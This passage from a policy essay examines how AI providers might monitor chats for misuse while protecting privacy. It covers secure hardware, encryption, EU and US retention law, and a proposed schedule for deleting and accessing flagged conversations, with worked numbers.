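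One way to do this is with secure hardware. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that runs a program in isolated memory, so even the computer's operator should not be able to see the data inside. The hardware also produces a signed statement identifying the program, a step called remote attestation. The user's phone can compare this statement with a published version of the program before sending anything. A monitoring program could then read conversations inside the protected area and release only alerts about misuse.

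Large companies already use this technology in consumer services. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes a system that uses remote attestation and protected hardware from AMD and NVIDIA. NCC Group (2025), a security firm, spent 100 person-days reviewing Google's Private AI Compute, including its "AI Safety Modules". The review covered only part of what users have to trust, because it excluded the underlying AMD-based platform and the phone apps.

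Remote attestation can show which program is running, but not whether its judgments are correct. A classifier that wrongly flags toxicologists would still make the same mistakes in secret. In a talk for the USENIX computing association, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems (Tetali, in *Improving Safety with Privacy*).

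Providers must change their classifiers as attacks change, and any new version could release more information than the last, so someone outside the company would have to check each one. After a serious attack, the provider would also want to read the attacker's conversations, but if it builds in a way to unlock them, courts and police can demand that the provider use it.

Another possibility is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate a result without decrypting the data. The result is encrypted too, so if only the user had the key, the provider could calculate a safety score but couldn't read it. The method also usually takes much more computing power than processing unencrypted text.

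Providers can also monitor totals instead of individuals. Under differential privacy, a provider adds random noise to a count so that including or leaving out any one person barely changes the likely result. The probability of any result can change by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If each person is counted once and ε is 0.1, the noise typically changes the total by about 10.

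With that much noise, a provider could still see that roughly 3,000 people had used a new jailbreak in a week, but could not tell from the total whether any particular person was among them. The total would be enough to show that the weakness needed fixing, but not to justify banning anyone.

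## What retention and access rules follow?

Neither the European Union nor the United States sets a fixed limit on how long an AI provider may keep flagged conversations. European law requires the provider to justify whatever period it chooses. American federal law sets a minimum retention period for child-abuse reports and lets providers decide how long to keep most other flagged conversations.

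### What the law already requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep data that identifies people only as long as its stated purpose requires. The regulation sets no fixed period, so courts have to decide case by case. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against SCHUFA, a German credit agency that waited three years to delete records of people's release from their debts. The public insolvency register deleted the same records after six months, and the court held that a private agency could not keep them longer.

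If a flag counts as data about a criminal offence, Article 10 of the GDPR generally requires a private company to have specific authorisation in EU or national law to process it. It is unclear whether a provider's own suspicion counts. British law, which derives from the GDPR, expressly includes alleged offences. A flag for planning a murder is an allegation of an offence, but a flag for asking how a virus spreads may not be.

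Europeans can ask a company to erase data it no longer needs. Article 22 also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have a legal or similarly serious effect on someone. When a company's contract with a user requires such a decision, the user can demand a human review and contest the result. An automatic ban might fall under Article 22 if it cut off an account that someone needed for work, but a single blocked reply probably would not. In a second SCHUFA case, the court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it to accept or reject a customer. The ruling would matter if AI companies began to exchange safety scores.

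The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes some organisations keep logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, to be able to record events automatically. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The act also applies to companies outside the EU if anyone uses their system's output in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

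A general-purpose chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system merely because someone might ask it about weapons. The EU's duties for high-risk systems would apply to an employer that used a chatbot to rank applicants, and the logs would be used to trace how the system worked, not to identify suspicious users. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

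American providers don't have to monitor their users, but they must preserve the contents of any child-abuse report they file. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) set the period at 90 days. Congress extended it to one year in the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), and allowed providers to keep the material longer to prevent the online sexual exploitation of children. Providers must also preserve related files that may give context about the reported person, so some harmless material can be stored with the report.

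These rules can conflict when an American provider reports a European user. US law requires the provider to preserve the conversation for a year, but the GDPR lets a provider refuse erasure because of a legal duty only if that duty comes from EU or member state law. The provider would need another ground for keeping the conversation, such as a likely legal claim. The AI Act avoids a similar conflict by letting data protection law override its six-month retention minimum.

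American breach-notification law doesn't limit how much sensitive data a company keeps before a leak, as Christakis (2026) notes in the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*

### Proposals to keep more and to keep less

Some researchers see a case for requiring more records. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, considers a duty modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes American banks record certain transactions. If the law only required AI providers to report the misuse they found, some might stop looking for it. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. Ansari argues that duties to identify customers and keep records could in principle extend to individual AI requests, although these are very numerous and programs generate many of them.

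De Mello Barreto would limit any such duty. The law could require deletion after a set period unless a warrant preserved the record, forbid the bulk transfer of unflagged conversations, and let users sue over improper access. De Mello Barreto does not specify the period, and accepts that such extensive safeguards may be unnecessary.

Other proposals would restrict providers without requiring new records. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) warns about the risks of keeping chat data indefinitely. EFF wants companies to reduce the data police can obtain, fight bulk demands in court and warn users before complying with any demand. Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* would require companies to disclose how long they keep data and which outsiders have access to it. *Between 988 and 911*, a report listed by the Social Science Research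 Council, would have providers publish and follow a policy on violent planning but would not impose a general duty to monitor. *The Surveillance State*, by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, calls for access logs and separate encrypted storage for any chats that a court orders a provider to preserve.

The schedule below combines some of these ideas with rules that nobody is known to have proposed for AI logs. The table marks those rules as inferences, and all the time limits are inferences too.

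| Rule | Who proposed it | Precedent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete unconfirmed flags after 30 days | De Mello Barreto, for deletion after a set period | Next-day deletion of approved gun buyers' details | Loses cases that build up slowly |
| Keep confirmed serious cases for two years, and renew only with written reasons | Inference | US rule on police intelligence files | Staff time |
| Delete the score with the text | Inference | British ban on copies of deleted DNA profiles | Shorter history of violations |
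| Allow few reviewers, and require two people for searches and copying | Inference, from Anthropic's limits on reviewers | Two-person rule at the National Security Agency | Slower investigations |
| Keep tamper-proof access records and block bulk export | Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, for access logs; the rest is inference | Anthropic's access log | Less convenient research |
| Disclose only relevant excerpts | Cheon and colleagues | "Minimum necessary" rule for US health records | Repeat requests |
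| Tell users about disclosures | EFF; Cheon and colleagues | Right to a list of some health-record disclosures | May warn a suspect |
| Never send outsiders a bare flag | Inference | Misuse of ratings from the Gangs Matrix | Fewer warnings between companies |
| Let users contest decisions, and correct every copy | Inference; De Mello Barreto proposes a right to sue | Court order in Ibrahim's case | Staff time |
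| Allow outside audits and publish error rates | De Mello Barreto and Data & Society, for outside oversight; error rates are inference | Yearly audits of contractors that store child-abuse images | Outsiders read private text |

### When to delete

Anthropic deletes business conversations with its most capable models after 30 days by default, but a software flag alone exempts a conversation from that deadline. Under the schedule, the provider could keep a conversation longer only if a person read it and recorded why it was a serious violation. The provider would delete flagged conversations that reviewers dismissed or never read after 30 days. It would delete confirmed cases after two years unless someone other than the original reviewer explained in writing why it still needed them.

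A provider that fears lawsuits might confirm every flag and renew every case. Requiring written reasons makes this more work but wouldn't prevent it, because staff can paste the same sentence into thousands of files. The provider would also have to publish the share of flags it confirms and cases it renews, and outside auditors would have to read some of the reasons.

If a court or the police required the provider to preserve a record, the provider would move that record to separate storage and delete it when the requirement ended. Otherwise a temporary order could become a reason to keep the record permanently.

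### A comparison at 10,000 flags a day

Suppose a provider flags 10,000 conversations a day and reviewers confirm 5% of them (both figures are invented). If it kept every flagged conversation for two years, it would hold 10,000 × 730 = 7.3 million records. Under the schedule, which keeps confirmed cases for two years and other flags for 30 days, it would hold 500 × 730 = 365,000 confirmed cases and 9,500 × 30 = 285,000 other flags. The total would be 650,000 records, or 91% fewer.

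| Limit for unconfirmed flags | Records held | Reduction from 7.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 460,000 | 94% |
| 30 days | 650,000 | 91% |
| 60 days | 935,000 | 87% |
| 90 days | 1.22 million | 83% |

Any limit in this range removes most of the records, so the choice should depend on how much each extra month improves safety. With the FBI's gun-buyer records, a 30-day limit would have preserved 49% of the retrievals and a 60-day limit 82%. If AI misuse came to light about as quickly, 60 days would be a better choice than 30. Providers could check whether it does by noting the age of the oldest record that helped in each investigation, and they could publish the results.

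The shorter schedule would lose some investigations:

- The provider could not connect a patient attacker's questions if they were more than 30 days apart and no reviewer had confirmed any of them.
- A provider that discovered a new jailbreak could not find out who had used it six months earlier, unless it had confirmed those cases at the time.
- Reviewers could not return to flags they had dismissed months ago after the company changed its criteria.
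- After an attack, investigators could not reconstruct the attacker's early questions or judge whether the provider should have noticed them. Victims' families might lose evidence for a lawsuit.

The provider could reduce the second loss by keeping the text of successful jailbreaks without account details. It could then test new defences against attacks known to have worked, but still couldn't identify the attackers. It would also have to check the text for names, because people sometimes identify themselves in a prompt.

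Records in the smaller log would be more incriminating on average, because confirmed cases would make up 56% of it, compared with 5% of the larger log. A thief would have less sorting to do, but stealing the larger log would yield the same confirmed cases and another 6.65 million records.

If a provider received 10,000 flags a day, reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 146 full-time employees. A provider with fewer reviewers would have to start with the flags most likely to indicate serious harm and let the rest expire unread.

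### Why a score should expire with its text

Once the text is gone, neither the user nor the provider can check whether the score was right. Suppose a user applies for access to a less restricted model in 2031, and the provider finds a high score for chemical weapons from 2026. The user says the question was about treating a poisoned patient. A reviewer might be able to check this in a minute by reading the conversation, but with only the score, they have to trust either the user or a classifier that the provider may have replaced years ago.

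Scores can quickly become out of date. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its biology safeguards in August 2026 and now considers most of the previously blocked requests safe enough to answer. If the earlier blocks led to stored flags, the company's seven-year limit would still let it keep some of the scores until 2033.

Deleting both a conversation and its score after two years would protect privacy more than deleting only the conversation. Keeping the score alone is still better than keeping both for seven years, because a score reveals less than a conversation. A provider that deletes both can keep totals without names to study long-term trends. If it wants to remember a dangerous user, it can renew the case and keep the evidence. The drawback is that a user who broke the rules once every three years would look like a first offender each time.

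Bans raise the same problem. OpenAI publishes no maximum period for keeping data about banned accounts, and a phone number on a ban list implies that its owner did something wrong, even without a score. Under the schedule, the provider would either renew the ban and its evidence together or let both expire. Some fraudsters would return after their bans expired, and the provider would have to catch them again.

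OpenAI should also delete each alert it receives through Private Safety Processing when the customer's copy of the text expires, unless someone has opened a case. The customer can contest the alert only while that copy exists.

### Who may open the log

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the business conversations that the company retains from its most capable models. If software flags a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers can open it. They cannot export or download the data, according to *AI Advisory*, a notice that the security company JetStream sent to its customers. Users of consumer chatbots typically cannot tell who may access their conversations, as Christakis (2026) found in the first part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* Providers should publish how many employees and contractors have access.

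No AI provider is known to require two people to approve access to its log of dangerous queries. The National Security Agency introduced a two-person rule for its system administrators after Edward Snowden, working alone, copied a large number of its files. The same rule would stop a thief with one reviewer's password from copying a provider's log.

One reviewer could open a new flag alone, but searching the whole log, opening someone's older records or copying anything out would require two people. In an emergency, one reviewer could act alone and a second could check the decision within a day. Requiring two people to approve every review would slow urgent cases and could double the number of reviewers in the worked example to about 290.

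Engineers may object to a ban on bulk export because they need thousands of flagged conversations to train better classifiers. They could train the classifiers inside the protected store, on text without account details, and export only the finished classifiers. This would be less convenient, and they would still have to test whether the classifiers had memorised private text.

Access logs deter misuse only if somebody reads them. Each entry should show who opened a record, when and why, but not repeat what the user wrote, since that would create another copy of the conversation.

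### What may leave the company

Cheon and colleagues propose that a provider reporting someone to the police send only relevant excerpts and necessary identifying details. The police could seek the rest through legal process. But an excerpt can mislead. A detective who receives a paragraph about shooting a sheriff, without the 200 pages of the novel around it, may take it for a plan. The provider should therefore include anything that suggests an innocent explanation, along with its reviewers' doubts, even if this makes the report longer.

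Litigants can demand more records after the first disclosure. According to Christakis, the news organisations suing OpenAI obtained an order for 20 million conversations and sought another 108 million within three months. Providers should contest broad demands and offer a smaller sample first. They may lose, as OpenAI did when it tried to supply only conversations that matched certain search terms.

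De Mello Barreto suggests that the law could bar the police from using a conversation they receive for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if it contains evidence of another crime. This would give users more confidence than the judicial approval that Cheon and colleagues propose, but it would be hard to defend if the police had to ignore a confession to murder. Judicial approval seems more workable.

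Providers should normally tell users when they have disclosed their conversations, but a warning could help a suspect escape or destroy evidence. Cheon and colleagues would delay notice until the danger had passed, and let the provider withhold notice that would obstruct an investigation. The provider would have to record its reasons. It should also set a date for reconsidering them, or a delay could become permanent.

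Providers should never give outsiders a flag without the conversation that triggered it. London councils and landlords could not judge the ratings they received from the Gangs Matrix, and another AI company would be no better able to judge a score for "chemical weapons". Sending the conversation too would expose the user even more, which is a good reason not to share individual cases unless the danger is serious. Companies can usually warn each other about a new jailbreak without naming the people who tried it.

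### Redress and outside checks

A user whose account is banned should be able to see the conversation that led to the ban, explain it, and appeal to a different reviewer. If the appeal succeeds, the provider should delete the flag and notify everyone who received a copy, so it must keep a list of recipients.

Appeals could help attackers learn what the classifier detects. The provider can reduce this risk by showing the user the conversation and the rule it broke, but not the classifier's score or threshold. An attacker can already learn a lot by changing a request until the model answers it.

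Most people in the log would never appeal a flag, because nobody would tell them about it. Deleting records early protects them without requiring them to do anything.

It also makes auditing harder, as it did with the FBI's gun-buyer records. Auditors of an AI log would need to draw a random sample every month, before the unconfirmed flags expired. Suppose about 5% of flags are correct, and the auditors want to estimate that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The number of conversations they need is:

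n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

Reading the conversations at five minutes each would take one person about 152 hours, or roughly a month of work. The auditors could work on the provider's premises with names removed from the records, but strangers would still be reading private conversations.

US law already requires contractors that store child-abuse images for the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children to encrypt the images, limit access to as few employees as possible, and undergo a yearly independent cybersecurity audit. A log of dangerous AI queries also needs an accuracy audit, since a secure log can still contain errors.

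The provider should publish the results, including the share of flags that auditors judged dangerous and the outcomes of its referrals when the police supply them.

Most state chatbot laws that require a procedure for suicidal users also require companies to report how many they refer for help. These published totals will probably be inaccurate because language models miss some indirect signs of suicidal thoughts, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. Auditors would not see the missed cases if they sampled only flagged conversations. They could test the classifier on invented conversations or add a small random sample of unflagged ones, though sampling more real conversations would further reduce users' privacy.

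### What if a deleted record could have prevented a killing?

A large provider that follows this schedule will probably, at some point, delete a flag on a user who later kills someone. The victim's family will ask why the company deleted the evidence, and knowing that it also deleted millions of harmless records will not comfort them much.

The schedule would still have kept the conversations in the Tumbler Ridge shooting case, because OpenAI had confirmed a violation eight months before the attack.

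The Southport murders are a better argument against early deletion. If Prevent had deleted closed cases after 30 days, staff assessing Axel Rudakubana's third referral might not have known about the first. They had that information and still closed the case, but a more careful reviewer could have used it to see a pattern.

The schedule could allow for such cases by letting reviewers keep a flag that worries them but falls short of a confirmed violation, as long as they write down what worried them. If they kept another 2% of flags in the worked example this way, also for two years, the provider would hold 790,000 records, still 89% fewer than if it kept everything.

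Reviewers who feared blame might mark far too many flags to be kept. If they kept half of all flags for two years, the total would rise to 3.8 million. Auditors would need to check whether the written concerns were specific to the person or just a way to avoid deletion.

That exception wouldn't help with flags that nobody read. For an unread flag to prevent a killing, something new must lead a reviewer to look at it, the old text must change the reviewer's decision, and the police must stop the attack. As an invented example, suppose ten future killers a year have unread flags that the schedule would delete, and the chances of these steps are 20%, 30% and 30%. Keeping the flags for two years would prevent 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18 killings a year, or about one every five and a half years. A reasonable person might accept 6.65 million extra records to save that life.

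Hiring more reviewers would help with the same cases as retention. A reviewer who read a flag in its first month could act before an attack, without waiting for the killer to attract attention again. More reviewers would also clear harmless people sooner. But they cost more than storage, so a provider may prefer to keep everything and read little of it.

Keeping records for a long time can also do serious harm if a record leaks or an old flag leads armed police to the wrong person. Nobody has measured how these harms compare with the attacks old flags might prevent.

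The chance that keeping records might prevent one killing can't by itself determine how long to keep them, because the same argument would support extending any limit. A two-year limit would fail if the attacker waited three years. The argument would also justify keeping everyone's unflagged conversations, since a killer may never trigger the classifier. Supporters of longer retention need to show how many more attacks each additional month is likely to prevent.

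The case for keeping flags longer is strongest for biological weapons, where a single missed attacker could kill thousands of people. A provider could keep unconfirmed flags in that category for six months and require two people to open them. If the category made up 5% of the unconfirmed flags in the worked example, this would add only about 71,000 records. But most of the people affected would probably be biologists, doctors and students, and the most capable attackers might still escape detection. Ansari finds that current tools for monitoring and controlling AI use work only against users of low to medium capability, and only if the company running the model cooperates. A provider that wants the longer period should therefore have to publish evidence that flags between one and six months old have helped it find dangerous people.
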